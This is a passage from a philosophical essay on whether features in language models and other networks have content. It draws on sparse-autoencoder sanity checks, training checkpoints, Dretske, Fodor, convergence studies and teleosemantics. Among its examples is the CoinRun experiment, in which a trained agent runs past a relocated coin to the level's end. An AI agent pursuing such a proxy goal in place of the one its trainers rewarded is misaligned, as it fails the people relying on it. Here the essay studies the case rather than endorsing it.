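In the paper's examples, one feature in the step-0 model was most active on "trainers", in passages about tennis coaches, training devices and running shoes. A feature in a fully randomised model was most active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. Its automated description referred to people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", which is far more abstract than anything the feature responded to. By comparison, a feature in the trained model was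 active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. But some features of the trained model were no better than the random ones. One in its first layer was active on "Security", and another had a long, vague description that mentioned hyphens, commas and prepositions.

Trained and random models were easier to tell apart in other experiments. Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which description scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, as in their own results for small models. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in models trained on records of chess games than in random ones. They suggest that the chess models differed so much because a concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything as distinctive in the input as "serendipitous",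 a rare word that already corresponds to a concept. A network has to combine several pieces of information to detect a fork, while people have already done much of the sorting in text by using the same word for similar things.

The results therefore don't show that training adds nothing to a language model's features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the newer title makes clearer that the problem is with the scores.

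### Randomising the autoencoder

SAEs are themselves trained, so a feature might look tidy because of the SAE's training rather than the model's. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the trained language model unchanged. Heap and colleagues had done the reverse, training ordinary SAEs on random models. Korznikov and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about whether an SAE finds the units a trained model actually uses, not about what random models contain.

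In one experiment, sparse autoencoders were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B under three separate restrictions. The first fixed every decoder row at a random vector. The second let the decoder rows move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more, an angle of at most about 37 degrees. The third fixed the encoder columns at random values, so training could change only the threshold at which each feature turned on and what it wrote back into the model.

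Korznikov and colleagues scored each SAE in several ways, including explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures. For probing, they picked the one feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language people speak there. The table gives results for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

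| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the best restricted SAE on each measure with the fully trained SAE. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained one, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. On interpretability, measured by how well descriptions predicted which passages activated a feature, they scored 0.87 against 0.90. These differences are small, but no single restricted SAE did this well on all three measures. The 0.69 for probing also comes from a decoder whose random vectors followed the overall spread of the model's real activations, so they used some information about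 the model.

The best interpretability and editing scores came from the SAE whose decoder could move a little, which may be more freedom than it sounds. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is the sum of 0.8 times the starting vector and 0.6 times a unit vector at right angles to it, which training can choose freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder row under this restriction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a true feature direction, but it could still reach 0.6. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free part to about 0.31, the causal editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still fairly close to the fully trained SAE.

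The random encoder is the more relevant test of what triggers a feature, because a feature with a random decoder row can still learn when to become active, and descriptions of features mostly describe when they are active. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7, which is a clear drop but still surprisingly many for random triggers. Korznikov and colleagues note that among as many features as the SAE had (73,728), some will match a given concept by chance.

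They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation vector. Some features occurred much more often than others, as happens in real models. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but one kind, TopK, recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. All four found mainly the most common features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and the other three almost none. On real activations, however, TopK had no such advantage over its restricted versions.

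An SAE can thus reconstruct activations well from the wrong parts. Even if the lighthouse feature has a good description and editing it works, the model may have no such unit. The information about lighthouses might be spread over several directions that the SAE happened to divide in a convenient way. It would still be in the model, but a theory of content would need a different carrier for it.

### Features at successive stages of training

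Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't show how the difference arose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a mathematical account of how training shapes internal representations is beginning to emerge. In the meantime, researchers can compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training.

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature. As *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, each SAE numbers its features in its own way, and SAEs trained from different random starts learn partly different features. Feature 500 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 500 at the next. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore used a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several checkpoints together:

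f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

Here x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder tables, but all checkpoints share one list of feature activations, f. The same feature can contribute strongly to one checkpoint and hardly at all to another.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to a Pythia model with a billion weights and tested it on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a noun. The model's accuracy rose from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They compared checkpoints saved after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

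To find which features mattered, they estimated how far switching off each one would shift the model's preference from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They called this the feature's indirect effect (IE). They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total for all three:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

A feature that detected singular uses of "woman" had its largest effect at the first checkpoint (0.55), a small one at the second (0.10) and a moderate one at the end (0.34).

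Early in training, many of the important features responded to specific word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans" or "-ists" in "elitists". By 4 billion tokens, more of the important features covered whole groups, such as plural nouns for people. At 286 billion tokens, they included a detector for prepositions and another for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". Accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens, so training kept changing which features the model relied on after it had learned the task. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages similarly replaced features for particular languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

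Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models become less tied to single tokens in later layers. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar change in one middle layer over the course of training. They also found it among features that affected the model's choice of verb, which adds evidence that the model uses such features. This evidence calls for some caution because people wrote the feature descriptions by hand, and the study estimated effects with a gradient method instead of switching each feature off. The crosscoder also gives each feature a single activation for all the checkpoints together, so the study tracks when a feature becomes important but not how its triggers change. If a detector for "woman" gradually turned into a detector for people, the crosscoder might record one feature fading and another appearing.

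### Do untrained features have content?

These experiments create a difficulty for anyone who thinks that a feature is about whatever reliably triggers it:

1. Some features in untrained networks respond reliably to recognisable kinds of input.
2. If reliable triggering is enough for content, these features have content.
3. So either untrained features have content, or reliable triggering is not enough for it.

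The later work on vision gives some reason to doubt step 1, since number units mostly disappeared with more pictures and face units failed a stricter test. But features for single words are harder to dismiss. The word "Stark" always enters a random language model as the same vector, so we would expect some direction in the network to respond to it repeatedly, and a larger sample of text is unlikely to change this.

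Random models seem to lack abstract features, but abstractness is a poor test of whether a feature has content. By that test, a trained model's feature for security in general would have content, but its feature for the word "Security" would not, even though a feature can be about a single word. A feature's breadth tells us which group of inputs it responds to, but we still have to ask whether the feature has content, however broad or narrow that group is.

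If untrained features do have content, researchers can go on treating a feature's triggers as its meaning in any network. But a feature then needs very little to have content. Baek and colleagues found units in random networks for several kinds of object besides faces, and a researcher who tested more categories would probably find more. It also becomes hard to say what a mistake would be. If the "Stark" feature is active on "Starkville", nothing about the random network makes that an error, because the feature was never made a detector of people called Stark. A toad's prey detector is inborn, but it has an evolutionary history in which catching prey mattered, whereas the untrained network's weights came from a random number generator that would have produced them whatever the words meant.

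This answer also gives learning only a small role. The step-0 Pythia model could learn a great many groupings, so it counts as a flexible system if the capacity to learn is enough. Its features would then have had content before the model saw any text, and training would only have replaced some contents with others.

If reliable triggering is not enough to give a feature meaning, the "Stark" feature can respond to a word without being about anything, just as iron can rust in damp air without being about the air. And if a random model's features can get the same description scores as a trained model's, then a high score isn't enough to show that the trained model's lighthouse feature is about lighthouses. Researchers would also need to show something that the trained feature has and the random one lacks.

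If that further thing is a history of training, there is another problem. A random number generator could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce exactly the weights of a trained Pythia model. As with the threshold unit with hand-set weights, the two networks would behave identically, but only the trained one would have features with content. It would then be hard to use content to explain anything the trained network does.

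It still seems better to deny that triggering is enough for content. We would then have to stop inferring content from description scores, but that inference was doubtful anyway. If we instead accepted that features in random networks have content, we would have to give up the possibility that a feature can be in error.

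## Whether the training period settles what a feature is about

Philosophers often illustrate the disjunction problem with a horse and a cow. Suppose a state in a person's brain normally occurs when they see a horse, and one night a cow in a dark field produces the same state. If the state means "horse", the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. If it means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow", and the person made no mistake. The problem is named after the disjunction, which is the logical term for a list joined by "or", because we can always extend such a list to cover every cause.

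Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argues that the trouble comes from causation itself:

1. A causal theory holds that a state is true under a certain condition because that condition causes the state.
2. Only a condition that actually holds can cause anything.
3. So whenever the condition causes the state, the condition holds and the state is true.

One argument against causal theories of representation is that a picture can resemble a unicorn even though no unicorn exists to cause it. Fodor did not consider this argument decisive, and still thought that something like a causal theory was the best hope of explaining representation. Such a theory needs a way to distinguish the causes that determine a state's content from its other causes.

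Cows are one kind of unwanted cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also lists electrodes in the brain, questions such as "What kind of animal is named Fido?", and the pattern of light at the eye that links the animal to the mental state. Features in language models have similar causes. A lighthouse feature might respond to a riddle about a tower with a lamp, or become active because a researcher has artificially raised its activation, and lighthouses affect it only through tokens.

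### Dretske's learning period

In a book of 1981, Fred Dretske proposed that learning picks out the right causes. The argument, as Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises it, comes to this when applied to horses:

1. A state carries the information that something is a horse only if, given the state, the probability that it is a horse is 1.
2. So a state cannot carry false information.
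3. Beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief is not simply the information it carries on a given occasion.
4. During learning, a teacher shows the learner horses and other things and corrects the responses, until the learner has a state that occurs in response to the information that something is a horse.
5. The content of that state is the information it developed to carry during this period.
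6. Other things may produce the state later. It still has the content "horse", and on those occasions the content is false.

Dretske compares a brain state to a patch of blue ink on a map. The patch means there is water at that place because map-makers use blue for water, and it still means this if a careless map-maker has put a lake in a desert. Nobody assigns meanings to brain states in this way, so they must get their meanings through learning. A child who has learned to recognise birds and then calls an airplane "bird" has a false belief, because the airplane produced a state that developed to carry information about birds.

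Dretske has reasons for his strict demand that the probability be 1. Information should survive copying, so if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9 this can fail. If B makes A 91% likely and C makes B 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely. There is also no natural place for a lower threshold. If we draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not learn from the draw alone that the ball is red. Dretske softens the demand by treating some background conditions as fixed. A voltmeter with a sound spring carries information about voltage, even though the spring could break.

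Even so, a feature in a trained network would rarely meet this standard. Suppose that late in training the lighthouse feature was active on 1,000 passages, of which 940 were about lighthouses and 60 about water towers on headlands. When the feature was active, the probability that the passage was about a lighthouse was then 0.94. By Dretske's definition, the feature carried the information that the passage was about a lighthouse or a water tower on a headland, but not the information that it was about a lighthouse. The "or" was therefore already part of the information the feature carried during training.

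In *Covariance II* and the chapter that follows it, the philosopher Robert Cummins makes a similar complaint about living learners, who seem to learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly. Dretske could count only the cases that end in perfect identification as learning, but there may be no such cases. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers matched every label on their training pictures, but one of them did so even when the labels were random, so a perfect record on a finite set is not enough to give a response content.

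### When learning ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further objections from Fodor. One is that no principled line separates learning from what comes after it. Children use a word correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again, and may keep adjusting how they use it for years. If we can't say when learning ended, we can't say whether a child who called a cow "horse" made a mistake or was still settling what the word would mean.

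A language model with frozen weights seems to avoid this problem. Its developers can identify the last update to its weights, and everything the model processes afterwards comes after learning in a clear sense. This is an advantage over the child, but it depends on nobody changing the weights again. Developers commonly do change them after the main training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

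Suppose a developer freezes a model on Friday and lets people use it over the weekend. On Saturday, its lighthouse feature activates on a water tower. This is an error if the learning period ended on Friday, but if the weekend is only a pause, the feature is still acquiring its content. The model is the same on Saturday in either case, so whether it made an error would depend on whether the developer resumes training on Monday. If the developer made two copies on Friday and resumed training only one, the same activation would be an error in one copy and not in the other, even though the copies were identical on Saturday.

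The defender can avoid this by saying that a feature's content at any time is fixed by training up to the most recent update. On Saturday the feature has the content that training up to Friday gave it, and Monday's training may change it. This works, but it allows a feature's content to change at every update, and a large model goes through a great many updates. It also leaves open which part of the earlier training counts. Bayazit and colleagues found that the features important for subject–verb agreement went on changing long after a model's accuracy had levelled off. A feature that emerged early and has changed little since has a different learning period from one that emerged near the end, even though both are in the same model and stopped changing on the same day.

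The objection about where learning ends is weaker for networks than for children, because a researcher with saved checkpoints could trace when a feature's responses stopped changing. Some of the boundaries would still be arbitrary.

### The cow that was never shown

Fodor's other objection would apply even if every learning period had an exact end. Suppose a learner finishes training on Friday, and on Saturday seeing a cow in the dark causes the learner's "horse" state.

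1. The learner's dispositions on Saturday are the same as they were at the end of training.
2. So if the teacher had shown that cow in the dark at the end of training, it would have produced the state then too.
3. What information a state carries depends on what would produce it, as well as on what actually did.
4. So at the end of training the state carried the information "horse or cow", and Saturday's cow is not an error.

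Dretske has to accept step 3, because he thinks information requires a lawful connection, and lawful connections also hold in cases that never came up. On his view, if two telephones always ring together by mere coincidence, neither ring carries any information about the other.

One response is that the teacher meant the learner to acquire the concept "horse". But Dretske wanted to explain content without assuming any, and the teacher's intention already has content. An image classifier's teachers are the people who labelled its pictures, so appealing to what they meant would at best explain the network's content in terms of the content of their intentions.

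Another response is that the cow would have changed the learner, because the teacher would have said "no" and weakened the disposition. For a network, this correction is quite precise, since the training program would have computed a loss for the cow and adjusted the weights. Step 2 still holds, because the cow would have produced the state once. But the defender can say that content depends on which responses training would have preserved, rather than on which ones it happened to leave in place. This changes the theory substantially, and the case of a game-playing agent shows what the change would achieve.

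### An agent that ran past the coin

In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural-network agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agent was rewarded for touching a coin, which was at the far right-hand end of every training level. It learned to play well, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents missed the coin less often if it was somewhere else in a small share of their training levels.

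Some state in the network might become active when the agent reaches its goal. Training included only two relevant kinds of situation, those with a coin at the end of a level and those with neither a coin nor a level end. Moving the coin adds two more, a level end without a coin and a coin somewhere else. Since the state can be active or inactive in each of the four situations, there are 16 possible patterns. The two training situations rule out 12 of these, and the remaining four correspond to "coin", "level end", "coin at a level end" and "coin or level end".

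After training on the same two situations, the threshold unit from earlier can respond to different things, depending on its starting weights. Its inputs are now a constant 1, a 1 or 0 for whether a coin is present, and a 1 or 0 for whether a level end is present. If it starts with weights of (0, 0, 0), it fails to respond to the coin at the level end, so the rule adds (1, 1, 1). It then wrongly responds when neither is present, so the rule subtracts (1, 0, 0). This leaves weights of (0, 1, 1), which need no more corrections. The unit now responds to a coin anywhere and to a level end without a coin, so it has learned "coin or level end". If it had started with weights of (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), it would have made no mistakes in training and would have responded only to coins or only to level ends, respectively.

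The CoinRun agent behaved more like the unit that responds to level ends. If the state is active at level ends without a coin and inactive at coins elsewhere, then whether it is ever wrong depends on what we take it to represent.

| Supposed content | Active at a level end with no coin | Inactive at a coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| coin | mistake | mistake |
| level end | correct | correct |
| coin at a level end | mistake | correct |
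| coin or level end | correct | mistake |

Dretske discusses a parallel case in which a teacher trains a child to recognise water, and every sample of water also contains oxygen atoms. To find out which of the two the child has learned to respond to, Dretske suggests trying samples that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust or air. If the child doesn't respond to them, the child did not learn to respond to oxygen. Moving the coin is a test of this kind. Dretske's standard is which properties caused the positive responses during training, and the test suggests that properties of the level's end caused this agent's. If so, the agent made no mistake about coins, because it had never learned to respond to them.

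But this test would also imply that the child who called an airplane "bird" made no mistake. The airplane is a new sample, and the child responded to it, presumably because it has a winged shape, as the birds in training did. If new samples show what the child learned, then the child learned "winged thing in the sky" and was right about the airplane. Dretske counts the response to rust as evidence of what the child learned and the response to the airplane as an error, but he gives no rule for separating the two cases.

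A rule for choosing among the several pieces of information a state carries doesn't help much either. The rule, as Cummins explains it, is that the state's content is the most specific piece, the one that is not part of any other. In the CoinRun training levels, that would be "coin at a level end" plus anything else that was true of every such coin, such as its colour.

The revised theory, on which content depends on what training would have preserved, implies instead that the state is about coins and the agent was wrong. The game rewards touching the coin wherever it is. If training had included levels with the coin moved, running past the coin would have earned nothing, and training would have discouraged it. This answer is attractive because it relies on a fact about the training program and not on anyone's intentions. But it amounts to asking what the state was for, and Dretske took that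 direction in his later work by giving internal states functions.

The agent's behaviour also doesn't settle what the features inside it represent. The network might contain one feature that correctly detects coins wherever they are and another that drives the agent to the right. The agent would then recognise the coin but have no tendency to seek it, and nothing in the network would misrepresent a coin. The behaviour fits this account as well as the others. To distinguish them, researchers would need to find the features, record their activity in levels where the coin has been moved, and switch them off to see how the behaviour changes.

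The same ambiguity arises wherever two properties are correlated in training. Zhang and Wu's dot-counting network did worse on objects of more varied sizes. We can describe it as misjudging number, or as responding correctly to a mixture of number and size that matched number in its training pictures.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does without history. Cows produce the "horse" state only because they can look like horses, and horses produce it. If horses stopped producing the state, cows would stop too. But if the person learned to tell cows apart, horses would still produce it. The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, and not the other way round. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. A state S means "horse" if:

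1. it is a law that horses cause S;
2. for anything else that causes S, its causing S depends on horses causing S, and horses causing S does not depend on it;
3. this dependence holds at the present moment, whatever the order in which the connections arose.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had salivated at food. Without this condition, that dependence would suggest that salivation means food. Similarly, the CoinRun agent came to run to the ends of levels only because coins had been there, but it now runs to ends that have no coin and passes coins on the way. The connection with level ends no longer depends on any connection with coins, so on Fodor's theory a state that drives this behaviour is not about coins, and the agent made no mistake about them.

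Asymmetric dependence should be easier to measure in a network than in a brain, since researchers can change a network's weights and see which responses disappear. Here is an invented case. A feature receives one number for how clearly a picture shows four legs and another for how clearly it shows a mane, and its activation is

ReLU(legs + 2 × mane − 1.5)

A horse scores 1 for legs and 1 for a mane, so its activation is 1.5. A cow in daylight scores 1 and 0, which gives −0.5, so there is no activation. A cow at dusk, whose blurred outline looks a little like a mane, scores 1 and 0.5, so its activation is 0.5.

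To break the connection with horses, we can look for the smallest change in the weights that brings the horse's total down to zero. If w is the list of weights (1, 2, −1.5) and x is the horse's input (1, 1, 1), with a constant 1 for the offset, the new weights are

w′ = w − (w·x / |x|²) x

This gives (0.5, 1.5, −2), and the total for the cow at dusk falls to −0.75. Breaking the connection with horses therefore breaks the one with cows. The smallest change that stops the feature from activating for the cow at dusk, however, leaves its activation for the horse at about 0.94. The dependence is asymmetric, as Fodor's theory requires, so the feature would mean "horse".

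A toy horse with an enormous mane poses a problem. It scores 1 and 2, and its activation is 3.5. Silencing the feature for the toy also silences it for real horses, while silencing it for real horses leaves the toy at 1.5. By the same test, then, the feature means "toy horse with an enormous mane". In this example, the measure favours whatever activates the feature most strongly, which automated labelling already searches for. If so, asymmetric dependence would add little to a list of the feature's top examples.

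The result also depends on which changes to the weights we allow. With weights of (2, −2, −0.5), the feature is inactive for the horse but has an activation of 0.5 for the cow at dusk, so the connection with horses can break while the one with cows survives. Cummins objects to Fodor's theory on similar grounds. There are two ways to stop cows from producing the state: cows could stop looking like horses, or a horselike look could stop producing the state. The theory needs the first when we ask what happens without the cow connection, and the second when we ask what happens without the horse connection. Cummins admits to having no decisive reply to someone who builds both rules into the definition, but doubts that the definition would still explain why the state means "horse".

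The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Adams and Aizawa that an electrode could produce a brain state whether or not dogs or horses do. The objection applies directly to networks, because a researcher can use steering to activate a lighthouse feature whether or not lighthouses would activate it. Fodor's second condition then fails for every feature, unless we restrict it to causes that arrive through the input.

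That restriction makes intermediate causes a problem again. Lighthouses affect a language model only through words, so breaking the connection between the word "lighthouse" and the feature would also break any connection to lighthouses that ran through that word. But if people began to call lighthouses something else, the word would still activate the feature. This suggests that the feature is about the word, not about lighthouses. If the feature also responds to "beacon" and to the French word "phare", removing one connection leaves the others in place, and there may be no single connection on which all the others depend. Researchers could measure this kind of dependence, but that alone would not show that a feature is about lighthouses.

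### Models that arrive at the same arrangement

Agreement between models might settle what a feature is about when a single model leaves that open. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks represent things more similarly as they grow because they are all approaching a model of the same reality. If a vision network and a language network trained on different data both group horses apart from cows, that might seem to show that both have features about horses.

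Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the disjunction problem blocks this step. The evidence for convergence comes from testing whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. Agreement shows that the networks organise their inputs alike, but the test only compares activations with each other, so it includes no standard for when either network is wrong. For example, two CoinRun agents trained on the same levels might agree perfectly on this test and both run past the coin.

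Landau and Keren find support in a statistical result from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which shows that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in an activation vector. Suppose two networks of widths d_x and d_y process n inputs, and their activations are independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of one. The expected size of the correlations between them, squared and added up, is

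d_x d_y / (n − 1)

The chance similarity between unrelated networks is above zero. After the usual scaling, it is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the width of both networks roughly doubles it.

Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues prove that the best chance match exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. That limit is about 25% higher for the 48-layer networks.

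Researchers correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one network's activations in order, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, and recompute the similarity. Repeating this many times shows how much similarity arises by chance, and they count a score only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. When they report the best match among many layers, they compare it with the best match from each shuffle.

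After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall arrangement disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which inputs are closest to a given input, though not on how close they are. Chance affects this measure of shared neighbours much less. If each of 1,001 inputs has 10 nearest neighbours, unrelated networks share 1% of them on average, however wide the networks are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the various measures by how demanding they are and reach a compatible conclusion, that the Platonic hypothesis is about the most demanding kind of agreement but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the least demanding.

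This result gives the philosophical argument less support than Landau and Keren suggest. They describe it as a proof that larger models have more spurious correlations between activations and the properties under study, which would make it harder to tell which activations carry content. The proof is about chance similarity between two networks, not correlations between activations and properties of the world. It weakens the evidence that networks converge, but the disjunction problem would remain even if they converged completely.

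Many groupings fit any finite training set, so if networks trained on different data still group inputs in similar ways, the grouping is not arbitrary. This agreement makes it easier to predict how a network will sort new inputs. But if the networks all put cows at dusk next to horses, we still need a reason to call that a mistake. Landau and Keren suggest looking for that reason in what the activations enable a model to do and in how later parts of the model use them.

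## Whether training gives features a function, and which one

A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, which is why stopping counts as a failure. Some philosophers explain mistaken thoughts in the same way. Their theories, known as teleosemantics, hold that an internal state can be wrong because the state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, has a function that it sometimes fails to perform. Most versions take a thing's function to be the effect that explains why things of that kind exist. Pumping blood, unlike making noise, explains why animals have hearts, so it is the heart's function.

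### From indicating to having a function

In 1986 Dretske adopted a theory of this kind, on which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an example that made him doubt whether this was enough. Some sea bacteria that need oxygen-free surroundings contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the mud. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. In that case the magnets inside them have misrepresented their surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

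Dretske's first remedy was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Because the creature can keep learning new signs of the thing, there is no complete list of signs that could be the content instead of the thing itself. A frozen language model would fail this requirement, since its lighthouse feature can't acquire new triggers. By 1988, Dretske had apparently dropped the requirement for content in general, but he still held that content explains behaviour only if learning gave the state its role.

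This later account relies on recruitment. Suppose a rat has a brain state that occurs whenever a light is on but has no effect on what the rat does. Pressing a lever brings food only while the light is on, and the rat learns to press it then. In general terms:

1. A state C indicates a condition F.
2. A movement M brings a reward when F holds, but not otherwise.
3. Since C occurs when F holds, learning strengthens the connection from C to M.
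4. C now causes M because C indicated F, and this gives C the function of indicating F.

Wu (2026) objects in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the learning step presupposes a system already organised in the right way. The rat must already have states to connect, movements to connect them to, and something that counts as a reward. So recruitment doesn't explain how the first representations arose. It may still explain how a state acquires a function in a system that can already learn, which is what we need to know about features.

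In Ruth Millikan's theory, published in 1984, what a state represents depends on whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash represents danger. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys' alarm calls. One call sends the listeners up into trees, which is the right response to leopards, so the call is about leopards. On this view, an unreliable signal can still have content if it has been right often enough for its users to benefit. The lighthouse feature that was also active on 60 water towers failed the strict standard of Dretske's earlier theory, but it could meet this one.

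Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, developed an account that doesn't divide a system into parts that send signals and parts that use them, which makes it easier to apply to a network with many interacting parts. Shea defines the task functions of a whole system first. An outcome is a task function if:

1. the system produces it robustly, for instance despite small changes in the starting conditions; and
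2. either natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised it, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

An internal state then has content if some relation between it and the world, such as carrying information, helps explain how the system achieves the outcome.

Shea points out that when a macaque picks up a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. Similarly, reaching the end of a level earned the CoinRun agent a reward only because the coin was there. Training therefore directly stabilised touching the coin, and an agent that runs past the coin has failed. We reached the same answer earlier by asking what training would have preserved in other levels. Shea rejects theories of that kind because almost any outcome would be stabilised in some circumstances,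 and because what would happen in the future can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Appealing to the actual history of rewards avoids both problems.

This verdict on the agent's behaviour doesn't settle what its features represent, because a feature could correctly represent the end of the level even if the agent failed at its task.

### Recruitment by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes each weight w by

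Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, η is the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lighthouse feature is a single neuron with activation a, and that its only effect is to add v × a to the model's score for the token "beam". Let p be the probability the model gives to "beam", and let y be 1 if "beam" comes next and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual loss for language models, the formula becomes

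Δv = η(y − p)a

This is the threshold unit's learning rule with a probability in place of a yes-or-no answer. If a is 2, p is 0.2 and η is 0.1, then v rises by 0.16 when "beam" comes next and falls by 0.04 when it doesn't. On average, v grows if "beam" follows in more than a fifth of such cases. Training strengthens the neuron's effect on "beam" because the neuron's activity indicates that "beam" is more likely than the model expected, which is very close to Dretske's third step.

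Training also changes what activates the neuron. While the neuron is active, its incoming weights u change by

Δu = η(y − p)vx

where x is the neuron's input. If v is zero, so is Δu. In this example, training can adjust the neuron's triggers only by way of its effects. In Dretske's account, the indicator exists first and learning then finds it a use, whereas gradient descent shapes the indicator and its use together. A feature found by a sparse autoencoder has no weights of its own in the language model, so its history involves changes to many weights that together produce a direction and respond to it.

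Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a similar explanation of why features form. If distinguishing passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge helps a model predict the next token, training will lead it to distinguish them. A feature that exists because its effects lowered the loss has a function. The random network's "Stark" feature lacks such a function because training did not produce it. A trained feature that is only a by-product of other features also lacks one, so function can separate features within one network, which flexibility could not do.

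One objection is that training adjusts a network and doesn't select anything. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary at random, and the successful ones leave more copies of themselves. Gradient descent usually works on one network and calculates which way to move each weight. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion of selection, which requires only that some things are kept and others lost, even if nothing copies itself. Connections between brain cells would then undergo selection.

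Many training programs meet this looser condition quite literally, because they include weight decay, a steady pull towards zero:

Δw = −η(∂L/∂w + λw)

Here λ sets how strongly weight decay pulls connections toward zero. If ηλ is 0.001, a connection that makes no difference to the loss shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps, while the loss gradient counteracts the decay of a useful connection. Without weight decay, a useless connection might stay the same size. The objection would then count against theories that require selection, but not against Shea's, on which learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome directly.

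A drawback of a low standard for function is that very simple devices meet it. A reader commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune for success. The learning thermostat described earlier raises the same question. Someone who accepts that feedback can give internal states functions should probably accept that the thermostat's setting has one, and explain the difference between a thermostat and a thinker in some other way.

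### What predicting text selects for

Even if a feature has a function, we still need to know which one. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things and so catch flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander thinks the state that makes a frog snap represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes aren't sensitive to whether something is nutritious. Millikan thinks it represents food, because snapping benefited frogs by getting them food.

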